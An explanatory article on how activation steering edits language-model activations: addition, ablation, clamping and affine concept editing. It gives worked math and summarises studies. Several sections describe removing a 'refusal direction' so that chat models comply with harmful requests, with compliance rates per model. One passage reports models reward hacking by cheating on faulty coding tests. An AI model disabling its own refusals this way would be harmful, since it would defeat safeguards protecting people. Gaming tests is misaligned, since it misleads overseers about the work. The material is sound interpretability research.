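# Adding, ablating, clamping and affine editing: how a chosen direction is applied inside a language model

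## What does it mean to apply a direction inside a language model?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and prompting changes the input text. Steering changes neither. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering should be considered a form of adaptation alongside those two methods, largely because it is so easy to undo. Switching off the edit restores the original model. To make a model more formal, for example, someone first finds a direction in the model's internal space that goes along with formal tone, and then applies it. There are several ways to apply a direction, and they differ in how much else they change.

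### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector of numbers, typically a few thousand long, that the model computes for one token at one layer.

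Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output and adds it, so what travels up the stack is a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) After the last layer the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

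A vector added to this sum at layer 10 is still part of it at layer 30, unless a block in between adds its opposite. The blocks after layer 10 also compute their outputs from the altered sum, and attention carries the change to later tokens. The vector's direct contribution to later layers is easy to calculate, but the later blocks' responses to it are not, so algebra alone cannot determine which kind of edit disrupts the model least.

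### Concepts as directions

A single entry of a residual-stream vector rarely means anything by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes, so a concept may lie along any direction and involve thousands of entries. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

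That illustration is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on earlier tests but fewer than 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. Several models represent the days of the week on a circle, which is a clear counterexample to the strong version. How well a direction captures a concept also depends a lot on how one defines the concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

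*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for transformers, but that some concepts behave approximately linearly over a useful range. Steering needs only this weaker claim. Even so, a direction that controls a behaviour may be only part of how the model represents it. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline certain requests, which is the behaviour researchers have steered most.

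### From two sets of examples to a vector

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Take a few hundred formal sentences ("I should be grateful if you would send the report") and a matching set of informal ones ("can you send me that report"). Run the model on all of them and record the activation at one chosen layer and token position, such as the last token of each sentence. Average the formal activations, average the informal ones, and subtract:

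$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Here $D_+$ is the formal set, $D_-$ the informal set and $a(p)$ the activation for example $p$. Whatever the two sets share on average cancels out, so they should match in everything except tone. If the formal sentences were all about contracts and the informal ones all about football, the vector would also encode the difference in topic. Matched sets do not always exist, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show the behaviour.

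A theoretical argument supports this simple recipe. The labels "formal" and "informal" are a researcher's, and the model may use a related but different concept. EleutherAI, a research group, proved that the difference in means is then the safest choice. Pushing along it raises the output of every linear predictor that does better on the labels than a constant guess. Pushing in any other direction lowers the output of at least one such predictor or leaves it unchanged. The proof covers only whether the push goes the right way, not how large its side effects are.

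### Component, projection and length

Suppose activations had only two entries, so each one is a point on graph paper. The informal examples cluster around the point (1, 1) and the formal ones around (4, 5). The difference in means is (3, 4), an arrow 5 units long that points up and to the right.

That arrow points from the informal average to the formal one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing the arrow by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. From here on, "direction" always means a unit vector like this.

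To measure how formal a new activation at (5, 0) is, we take its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8), multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. This signed number is the activation's component along the direction. On the graph paper, a perpendicular from (5, 0) to the line through the origin along the direction meets that line at (1.8, 2.4), 3 units from the origin. The arrow from the origin to this point is the projection. The rest of the activation, (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to the direction and holds everything about the activation that the direction does not capture. The same arithmetic applies to activations with four thousand entries.

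In this example, the informal average has a component of 1.4 and the formal average has a component of 6.4. These differ by 5, the length of the original arrow, and neither is zero. Components also provide a quick test of a direction before it is used for steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects the examples of both classes onto the line through the two class means and checks how well the classes separate along it.

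### Layer, tokens and strength

Besides the form of an intervention, researchers must choose where to apply it and how large to make it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched for the layers at which steering reliably changed the intended behaviour and chose one near the middle, for instance layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. Other interventions act on every layer.

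Methods also differ in which token positions they edit. Ong and colleagues edit every token of the prompt and the reply. *Conversations* (2025), which steers emotional tone, adds its vector only at the last 15 positions of the prompt, because those were the most influential in an attribution analysis.

Strength is the hardest setting to compare across papers because it has no common unit. One study multiplies a unit vector, another multiplies the raw difference in means without normalizing its length, and Ong and colleagues include a factor that evens out magnitudes across layers. A strength of 4 can therefore be tiny in one paper and large enough to ruin the output in another. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), formal steering at strength 4 produced a sentence that began "Upon having having having", and informal steering produced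 a string of "kinda kinda kinda".

These choices are easy to confuse with the form of the edit. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a direction linked to refusal in each. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They added the direction at a single layer but removed it at every layer, so a difference between the two results could come from the form of the edit or from the number of layers edited.

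In practice, a researcher makes the edit with a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model produces its output. The hook changes the activation and passes it on, leaving the weights untouched. Toolkits can handle the hook for the user. In *Dialz* (2025), a Python package, the user names the layers to control, computes a vector from contrasting examples and sets a scalar for its strength. Some edits can also be made through an equivalent change to the weights, which needs no hook.

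### On-target and off-target effects

The on-target effect of an intervention is the change it was meant to produce, such as more formal writing. An off-target effect is any other change in behaviour. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports a harmless example from experiments that steered formality in nine languages. About 90% of the completions stayed in the correct language, and most of the rest switched to English, more often when the steering was towards informality.

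We should expect some spillover because of the geometry. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts to represent. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual account, which is that models therefore represent concepts as overlapping directions that are not at right angles. If the unit vectors for formality and politeness have a dot product of 0.2, moving an activation 10 units towards formal also moves it 2 units towards polite.

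However, the overlap between two directions is a poor guide to the side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another language model score the replies on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on what was mostly a four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The best measure of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The scores may be unreliable, because when one of the researchers rated samples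 blind, agreement with the automatic judge met the preset threshold on only four of 15 behaviours.

Scoring dozens of behaviours is expensive, and most comparisons rely on cheaper measures. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Lower is better. A token that the model had given a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the average, and one at 0.5 contributes 0.69. If an intervention raises the loss on ordinary text, it has made the model worse at predicting text that has nothing to do with the target. (Perplexity, which some papers report instead, is the exponential of the same quantity.)

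KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole distribution over next tokens before the edit, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of three candidate tokens from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one that actually follows, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. However, KL divergence penalizes every change, including improvements.

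Capability benchmarks test whether the model can still do its work. Common ones include MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems). Arditi and colleagues used all three, along with cross-entropy loss, but acknowledge that every measure of a chat model's coherence they tried is flawed. For example, a multiple-choice test would not detect replies that switch to English.

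On-target and off-target effects tend to rise together, whichever measure is used. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both at a range of strengths for 23 methods on two Gemma models and found this pattern throughout. No activation method beat a well-written steering prompt on the target behaviour without doing more damage elsewhere. A claim that one edit does less damage than another therefore means little unless we also know how much each changed the target behaviour.

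### The four forms

Additive steering adds the same scaled vector to every activation it modifies. Directional ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto the direction, so that the activation's component along that direction becomes zero. Clamping sets this component to a chosen value. It can also set the value of a feature in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Affine concept editing (ACE) replaces the component with that of a reference mean, which is the average activation of a chosen baseline class, and then adds a chosen multiple of the difference in means.

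## What does each form do to an activation?

All four forms change an activation's component along the chosen direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Additive steering adds to the old component, while directional ablation, clamping and ACE replace it with a fixed number. Most practical differences between the forms follow from this.

In the formulas below, $v$ is the activation before the edit and $v'$ is the activation after it. The direction is the unit vector $u$, so the component of $v$ along $u$ is the dot product $p = u^\top v$. The difference in means is $r$, with length $\|r\|$, and the reference mean is $\mu_0$.

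### The four formulas

Additive steering adds $c$ units of the direction, where a negative $c$ lowers the component:

$$v' = v + c\,u$$

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, instead add $\alpha r$, where $r$ is the difference in means. This is the same edit with $c = \alpha\|r\|$.

Directional ablation subtracts the projection:

$$v' = v - (u^\top v)\,u$$

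Clamping subtracts the projection and then puts $k$ units of the direction back:

$$v' = v - (u^\top v)\,u + k\,u$$

ACE puts back the reference mean's projection and $\alpha r$ instead:

$$v' = v - (u^\top v)\,u + (u^\top \mu_0)\,u + \alpha r$$

In the graph-paper example, the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a remainder of (3.2, −2.4). Adding the whole difference in means, (3, 4), gives (8, 4), which has a component of 8. Ablation leaves only the remainder. Clamping the component to 2 gives (4.4, −0.8). ACE, with the informal average as its reference mean, gives (4.04, −1.28) when $\alpha = 0$ and (7.04, 2.72) when $\alpha = 1$. Those results have components of 1.4 and 6.4, the same as the informal and formal averages. Addition overshot the formal average because this sentence started with a component of 3, already more formal than the informal average.

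Marshall and colleagues point out that dropping terms from the ACE formula gives the older methods. Keeping only $v$ and $\alpha r$ gives additive steering, and keeping only $v$ and the subtracted projection gives ablation. Dropping only the reference mean gives ablation followed by addition, a combination they credit to Arditi and colleagues. In the graph-paper example, this combination with $\alpha = 1$ produces a component of 5, which is below the formal average by 1.4, the component of the missing reference mean.

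A strength of zero has a different effect in each method. In additive steering, it leaves the model unchanged. In ablation followed by addition, it is the same as ablation alone, which Marshall and colleagues describe as giving an unpredictable level of the behaviour somewhere near the origin. In ACE, it gives the average level of the reference class.

### One affine form

An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. All four edits fit this pattern:

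$$v' = Mv + b$$

The matrix $uu^\top$ turns any activation into its projection onto the direction. Subtracting it from the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing, gives a matrix that removes the projection. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) this is

$$I - uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), as before.

| Form | $M$ | $b$ | New component |
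|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | $I$ | $c\,u$ | $p + c$ |
| Directional ablation | $I - uu^\top$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Clamping | $I - uu^\top$ | $k\,u$ | $k$ |
| ACE | $I - uu^\top$ | $(u^\top\mu_0 + \alpha\|r\|)\,u$ | $u^\top\mu_0 + \alpha\|r\|$ |

Ablation is thus clamping to zero, and ACE is clamping to a value calculated from the averages of two sets of examples. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, lists addition, ablation and an "affine" ablation as alternative ways to apply the same direction. Its affine ablation restores the mean of the examples without the behaviour, so it is ACE with $\alpha = 0$.

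Some edits fall between addition and clamping. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares steering vectors with LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning), which in its simplest version learns a second vector $w$ and a number $\beta$ and sets the component to $w^\top v + \beta$. This is additive steering when $w = u$ and clamping when $w = 0$. When $w = u/2$, it halves each input's component before adding $\beta$, so inputs still differ along the direction, but by half as much.

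The same algebra works for several directions at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) adds a weighted sum of directions, or removes an activation's projection onto the space they span. If two directions overlap, subtracting each projection separately would remove their shared part twice, so the removal formula corrects for the overlap. The paper uses addition to test whether a set of directions is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as evidence that the behaviour needs them. The ablation evidence needs care because ablation clamps a component to zero. If the behaviour then disappears, the model may have needed the direction, or zero may be far from any value the component normally takes.

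### What survives the edit

Suppose one sentence's activation has a component of 3 along the direction and another's has 7. Adding 5 gives 8 and 12, which are still 4 apart, while clamping to 5 sets both components to 5. In general, the difference between two activations after the edit is $M$ times the difference before it. The identity matrix preserves that difference, and $I - uu^\top$ removes its component along the direction.

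After an addition, the later layers still receive a stronger formality signal from one sentence than from the other, and the steered model's behaviour still depends on the prompt. Marshall and colleagues consider this a limitation for controlling a behaviour completely, but they accept that addition may suit someone who only wants to bias the model. Addition is also reversible, since subtracting $c\,u$ recovers the original activation. A clamp can't be reversed, because it makes activations that differed only in their component along $u$ identical.

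Addition also differs from the other forms when an edit is repeated. Applying an affine map twice gives $M(Mv + b) + b$. For addition this is $v + 2c\,u$, twice the original push. For the other forms, the second application removes the component along $u$ and puts back the same constant as the first, so the result is still $v'$.

Researchers often edit many layers, and additions accumulate across them. Adding 4 units at each of ten layers puts a total of 40 units into the residual stream, apart from whatever the blocks write in response. When ablating at ten layers, each ablation after the first removes only what the blocks have written along the direction since the previous one. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer and ablated it at every layer. Reversing this would not have been a fair comparison, because adding the full vector at every layer changes the activations far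 more than adding it once.

Clamps also come in one-sided versions. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, write them as rules for the component with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{cap: } p' = \min(p, \tau) \qquad \text{floor: } p' = \max(p, \tau)$$

A cap lowers components above the threshold $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged, while a floor raises components below $\tau$ to $\tau$. Neither is a single affine map, since each acts as the identity on one side of the threshold and as a clamp on the other. One-sided clamps therefore preserve some of the spread between inputs. Bao and colleagues describe a cap at zero, which ablates positive components and leaves negative ones unchanged.

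Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a floor to keep a chat model in its usual character. They call this activation capping, although the threshold is a lower limit. Their direction separates the default assistant from other personas the model can play. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the components along this direction in a large collection of the model's responses, some as the assistant and some in other roles, so the floor would leave three quarters of that collection unchanged.

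### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the direction represents formality, and three ordinary texts have components of 4, 5 and 6 along it, with a mean of 5. A stiff letter has a component of 9. We want to lower the letter's component to 5 while changing those of the other texts as little as possible.

Adding −4 brings the letter to 5, but it also moves each of the ordinary texts by 4. Clamping to 5 brings the letter to the same value and moves the ordinary texts by only 1, 0 and 1. Ablation disturbs the ordinary texts most, because it sets every value to zero, which moves them by 4, 5 and 6 and the letter by 9.

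If every component is shifted down by 5, the ordinary texts have −1, 0 and 1, and the letter has 4. The distances between the texts don't change, and neither does any difference in means computed from them. Someone who had only the direction and its length could not detect the shift.

| Edit | Ordinary texts at 4, 5, 6 move by | Letter at 9 moves by | Ordinary texts at −1, 0, 1 move by | Letter at 4 moves by |
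|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add −4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Ablate | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 1, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Clamp to 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 1 |

Addition moves everything by 4 in both cases, but ablation now moves the ordinary texts by only 1, 0 and 1, so it changes them less than addition does, where before it changed them more. Ablation is now the same as the calibrated clamp, because the ordinary mean is now zero. The clamp to 5 was the gentlest edit before, but it now disrupts ordinary text the most. It also moves the letter the wrong way, from 4 up to 5.

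Shifts of this kind happen in real models. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured where a model's default activations in other languages lie relative to the floor of Lu and colleagues, and concluded that thresholds calibrated on English text do not transfer. If a language's default activations lie below the English threshold, the floor would raise them even when the model is behaving normally. Marshall and colleagues make the related point about ablation that typical activations often lie far from the origin. Separate tests are needed to show why the zero point should be a reference mean and how well ACE works as a result.

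### The displacement rule

The displacement of an activation is the distance between $v$ and $v'$. Since all four forms move an activation along a unit vector, this distance is the size of the change in its component along that vector. The average displacement for any direction then follows from algebra.

Let the components of ordinary text have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average squared distance from the mean. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so its mean squared displacement is $c^2$, whatever the mean and variance are. Clamping moves an activation from $p$ to $k$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over ordinary text,

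$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-k)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-m)^2\big] + 2(m-k)\,\mathbb{E}[p-m] + (m-k)^2 = s^2 + (m-k)^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The result is smallest at $k = m$, where it equals $s^2$. The $s^2$ term remains for every choice of $k$ because clamping gives all activations the same component, which removes the spread between them.

Setting $k = 0$ gives a mean squared displacement of $s^2 + m^2$ for ablation. In the worked example, where the variance is 2/3, this is about 25.7, compared with 16 for adding −4 and 0.67 for the clamp to 5. After the shift, the displacement falls to 0.67 for ablation and rises to 25.7 for the clamp to 5. For ACE, the displacement is smallest when $u^\top\mu_0 + \alpha\|r\|$ equals $m$. With $\alpha = 0$, that happens if the reference class has the same average component as the text the model will run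 on.

Ablation disturbs ordinary text less than addition does when $|c|$ is greater than $\sqrt{s^2 + m^2}$, which is about 5.1 before the shift and 0.8 after it. Clamping to the ordinary mean disturbs it less than ablation does, unless that mean is zero, in which case the two are equal. Addition disturbs it less than any clamp does when $|c|$ is smaller than $s$. Addition therefore suits a small push along a direction where ordinary text varies widely.

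These comparisons take the strength of the addition as given, which can mislead when the edits have different effects on the target. Before the shift, adding −4 left the letter's component at 5, while ablation took it to 0. Reaching 0 by addition would take a strength of −9, giving a mean squared displacement of 81, compared with 25.7 for ablation. If both edits must bring a target's component to zero, ablation has the smaller mean squared displacement whenever the target's component is further from zero than the root-mean-square component of ordinary text.

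Clamping loses its advantage when the aim is to induce a behaviour in ordinary text. Suppose we want to raise the average component from 5 to 10. Adding 5 gives a mean squared displacement of 25, and clamping to 10 gives 25.7. No edit along the direction can raise the average by 5 with a mean squared displacement below 25, because the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The extra 0.7 comes from making all the texts equally formal. A clamp near the ordinary mean can therefore pull in outliers with little displacement overall, but addition is the better choice for shifting all the texts because it keeps the mean squared displacement to the minimum.

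A cap can pull in outliers while moving ordinary texts even less than a full clamp does. In the unshifted example, a cap at 5 brings the letter from 9 to 5 and moves the ordinary texts by 0, 0 and 1, so their mean squared displacement is 1/3, half that of the full clamp. Meek and colleagues instead average the absolute displacement per token, counting untouched tokens as zero. By that measure, a full clamp causes the least displacement when set to the median component rather than the mean.

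### Displacement and damage

The rule covers how far an edit moves activations at one layer. The damage to other behaviour also depends on how sensitive later layers are to that change, so even a small displacement can have a large effect.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that moves of equal size do different amounts of damage in different directions. They weight each move by how large activations typically are along its direction, because they reason that a push towards a crowded region disturbs many features at once. Across six benchmarks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, higher collateral damage by this measure correlated with lower accuracy (stronger than −0.9). Meek and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They divide displacement by the natural spread of activations, so a push counts for more in directions where activations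 vary little.

The two weightings can rank directions very differently by how safe they are to steer. But neither affects the comparison between the four forms if they all use the same direction at the same layer. Every displacement is then a multiple of $u$, and each weighting scales them all by a single constant.

That reasoning fails if sensitivity varies between inputs, and there is evidence that it does. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimated how strongly the next-token distribution responds to small pushes in four models. The response is concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and which directions matter depends on the context. An edit that moves activations on ordinary text very little on average could therefore still do harm if its few large moves fall on the most sensitive inputs.

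Later layers also dampen some changes to an activation. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), small perturbations of normal activations had little effect near the end of the model, though the tolerance varied with the direction of the perturbation. This favours addition in some cases, because many small moves could all fall within the tolerance while one large move from a clamp does not. Mean squared displacement gives large moves more weight, but it still counts moves that fall within the tolerance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an added vector through the layers and found that its effect along the direction decayed exponentially, so the displacement at the edited layer may overstate the effect on the output.

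In experiments that try more than one form, the differences have so far been smaller than the algebra might suggest. Meek and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B away from reward hacking, which in their experiments meant cheating to pass faulty coding tests. Capping the component at −8 and adding −2 each cut the rate of cheating from 27% to 3%. On ordinary coding problems, the model solved 77% with capping, 72% with addition and 75% with no steering. With 60 runs per setting, those figures are too close to tell apart. Meek and colleagues also report that capping moved activations less than addition did, but this brought no clear gain in problem-solving.

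Bao and colleagues trained steering vectors with both addition and clamping and found no essential difference between the two. Training may have hidden a difference, because it can adjust the vector and its strength to suit either edit. They recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation. Clamping takes at least four times as much arithmetic, but they estimate that in Llama-2-7B each edit adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to generate a token, so the difference in arithmetic is a poor reason to choose between them.

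## Why does the choice of zero point matter?

Directional ablation sets a component to zero, so it removes a concept cleanly only if the concept is absent at zero. Marshall and colleagues argue that earlier work assumed this, and they give two reasons to doubt it. First, most behaviours have a typical level other than "none". Ordinary prose, for instance, always has some degree of formality. Second, typical activations often lie far from the origin, so ablation may move an activation to values that later layers rarely receive.

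They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the phrase "linear representation". If the degree of formality is a linear function of the activation, it is the component divided by the length of the difference in means. If it is an affine function, we first have to subtract a constant:

$$\text{degree} = \frac{u^\top v - u^\top \mu_0}{\|r\|}$$

In the graph-paper example, the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3, and the difference in means has length 5. The linear reading gives this activation a degree of 3/5 = 0.6. The affine reading first subtracts the informal average's component, 1.4, and gives (3 − 1.4)/5 = 0.32, about a third of the way from the informal average to the formal one. The linear reading also gives the average informal sentence a degree of 1.4/5 = 0.28, when it should be zero.

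### Two conditions fix the edit

ACE follows from this affine reading and two requirements. Start with an edit that removes the old component and puts back an unknown constant $k_0$, plus the strength $\alpha$ times an unknown length $\ell$:

$$v' = v - (u^\top v)\,u + k_0\,u + \alpha\,\ell\,u$$

Marshall and colleagues require the edited activations to have the same mean as the concept-absent examples, $\mu_0$, when $\alpha = 0$, and the same mean as the concept-present examples, $\mu_1$, when $\alpha = 1$. Every edited activation has the component $k_0 + \alpha\ell$, so the two conditions become

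$$k_0 = u^\top \mu_0, \qquad k_0 + \ell = u^\top \mu_1$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $\ell = u^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which is the length of the difference in means. The conditions therefore leave only $\alpha$ to tune. In the graph-paper example, $k_0$ is 1.4 and $\ell$ is 5. With a unit vector instead of the full difference in means, a strength of 1 would give a component of 2.4 rather than the formal average of 6.4.

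The conditions apply to whole activations, but the algebra above only checks their components along $u$. This is enough for the example sentences, because the two class averages differ only along $u$ and have the same remainder, (0.16, −0.12) on the graph paper. For text unlike either set of examples, the edit still gives the right component, but the remainder can be anything. Experiments are also needed to test whether a model with the average component of a formal sentence actually writes formally, since the derivation doesn't cover behaviour.

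### Standardised control

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardised if a given strength makes the model show the behaviour to the same degree on every prompt. They add that the model should show the behaviour at a strength of 1 and not show it at a strength of 0.

They illustrate this with two requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for advice on changing career and one for help with a cyberattack. With additive steering, the model answered the first and refused the second at strength 0, and refused both at strength 1. With ACE, it answered both at strength 0 and refused both at strength 1. Addition does nothing at strength 0, so the comparison there is a little unfair, but the underlying problem occurs at every strength. Because addition preserves the differences between prompts, a shift large enough to bring a harmful request down to the harmless average also moves harmless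 requests far below it.

The same example shows why one might not want standardised control. Refusal is useful because it depends on the prompt, and an assistant that refuses to discuss career changes is useless. Standardised control is suited to testing whether a direction controls a behaviour, or to tasks that call for the same behaviour every time, such as writing formal letters from a bank.

### The tests on ten models

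Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. They used harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. They edited the residual stream at every token, at the output of one layer near the middle of the model. Later layers receive information only through the residual stream, so none could bypass the edit. Llama 3 70B Instruct then judged whether each reply was a refusal.

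For Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues plotted the probability of refusal against the strength, with one curve for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. Under a perfectly standardised method, the two curves would coincide. ACE brought the curves closer together than addition did, but they were closest slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues describe control as nearly perfect at −0.5 and 1.5.

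The derivation had predicted 0 and 1. A strength of −0.5 gives every prompt a lower component than the average harmless prompt has, so setting a harmful request's component to the harmless average was apparently not quite enough for the model to treat the request as harmless. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed, or that ablation may leave some information about the concept behind. In preliminary trials, LEACE, a more thorough erasure method, did not improve control and often made it worse.

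On the other models, ACE also gave more standardised control than addition, even where no method controlled refusal fully. However, Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by looking at steering results, and report that a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense. Their results are therefore closer to a best case than to what a new user should expect. They studied only refusal and ran no capability benchmarks. The judge's verdicts can't replace those benchmarks, because gibberish also counts as not refusing.

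### Nonsense from a recurrent model

The most striking result comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Such a network carries a running state from each token to the next instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the model produced digits, punctuation and fragments of words. With ACE at strength 0, it replied to the same prompt in fluent English.

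They present this as evidence for the affine view, and it fits. But they also inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was an "undesirably strong intervention" in this model, unlike in Llama 2. A simpler explanation, then, may be that any edit of that size would have broken the model.

The two explanations overlap, because ablation moves an activation by exactly its distance from zero along the direction. If ordinary components are far from zero, ablation has a bad reference point and is also a large edit. An equally large edit the opposite way could separate the two explanations. If the components of ordinary text were around 10, ablation would move them to 0, and the matching edit would clamp them to 20. If both edits produced nonsense, size would be the likely cause, but if only ablation did, zero itself would be the problem. Marshall and colleagues don't report such a test.

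The number of layers edited may also matter. "Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function" describes its ablation as a replication of the method of Arditi and colleagues, who edited every layer, but it always applies ACE at a single layer. If the ablation was also applied at every layer, the two methods differed in the number of layers edited as well as the zero point.

### Changing only the zero point

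Dang and Ngo (2026) made a much cleaner comparison in *Centered Ablation*. They applied plain ablation and ACE at strength 0 to eight chat models, using the same direction, layer and tokens for both, so only the zero point differed. They edited the residual stream after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to token scores remain, so their comparison does not test ACE at the middle layers, where Marshall and colleagues used it.

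Last-layer activations turned out to cluster far from the origin around one shared direction, as Marshall and colleagues had supposed. Ablation still uses the right zero point in a model whose refusal direction is at right angles to the average harmless activation, because that average then has a component of zero along the refusal direction. Dang and Ngo therefore measured the overlap between the two, as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and found values from 0.02 to 0.47.

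The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with in fluent text, and the percentage of its answers to harmless requests that differed substantially from the unedited model's.

| Model | Overlap | Complied: ablation | Complied: ACE | Rewritten: ablation | Rewritten: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
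| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 52 | 54 | 35 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 39 | 53 | 68 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 29 | 27 | 88 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 34 | 66 | 46 | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 10 | 69 | 44 | 72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 14 | 14 | 73 | 72 |

Changing the zero point made little difference in the three models with the smallest overlap, but a large difference in the two Llama models. Plain ablation had raised compliance from 9% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 7% to 10% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows no change for Gemma-2-9B, but half of its replies to harmful requests became repetitive text under ablation, compared with only 1% under ACE.

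The average position of each class helps to explain these differences. Dang and Ngo report it as the component divided by the activation's length:

| Model | Harmless average | Harmful average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.68 |

A bad zero point can make ablation too weak in one model and too strong in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, zero almost coincides with the harmless average, so there is nothing for ACE to correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, zero is about halfway between the two averages, so ablation moves a harmful request only about halfway to the harmless average, and 86% of the ablated model's replies still opened with a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, both averages are on the same side of zero. Moving a harmful request to the harmless average takes a shift of 0.24, but ablation shifts it by 0.68 and also shifts harmless requests by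 0.44.

### Too large, or in the wrong place?

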